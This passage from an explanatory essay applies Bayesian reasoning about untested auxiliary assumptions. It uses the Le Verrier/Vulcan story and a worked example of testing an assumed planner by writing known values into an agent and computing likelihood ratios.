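- He keeps explaining unwelcome results with new assumptions that nobody has tested separately.

A new assumption can still turn out to be right. Gershman (2019) gives the example of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, whose method led to the discovery of Neptune. He used the same method to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. If Ben rescues his account by saying that even the thought of cake tempts Ann, he can check whether a photograph of a cake changes what she orders.

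The clearest reason to abandon the prior would be finding that Ann and Ben reliably choose differently despite having the same rewards and beliefs. Suppose the tester writes Ben's values into Ann's network, 0.5 for salad and 0 for cake, and puts a cake in front of her. With Ben's planner she would take the cake 19 times out of 20. Instead she takes the salad ten times in a row. If her planner picks the option she values most and slips one time in 20, the probability of this result is 0.6. If it is certain that the tester wrote the values correctly, the result favours this planner over Ben's by about six trillion to one.

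Even here, doubt about the linking assumption matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tester wrote the wrong values, in which case ten salads would have a probability of 0.35 under either planner. The ratio then falls to 34 to 1. Provided the test shares no doubtful assumption with the earlier ones, its result lowers the probability of Ben's account from 88 to 18 per cent. If the chance of a mistake is only 1 per cent, the probability falls to 4 per cent instead.

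Ben could blame either his claim about Ann's planner or the tester's work. Philosophers disagree about how to divide blame in such cases, and *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian answer begs the question against those who think the problem has no solution. Ben can rely less on any general answer by having the tester write the same values into robots with known planners. If those robots choose as expected and Ann still takes the salad, he should stop using his own planner to interpret her. He could replace it with one that a tester has learned from agents like Ann whose rewards are known, so he need not adopt the other regular's planner.
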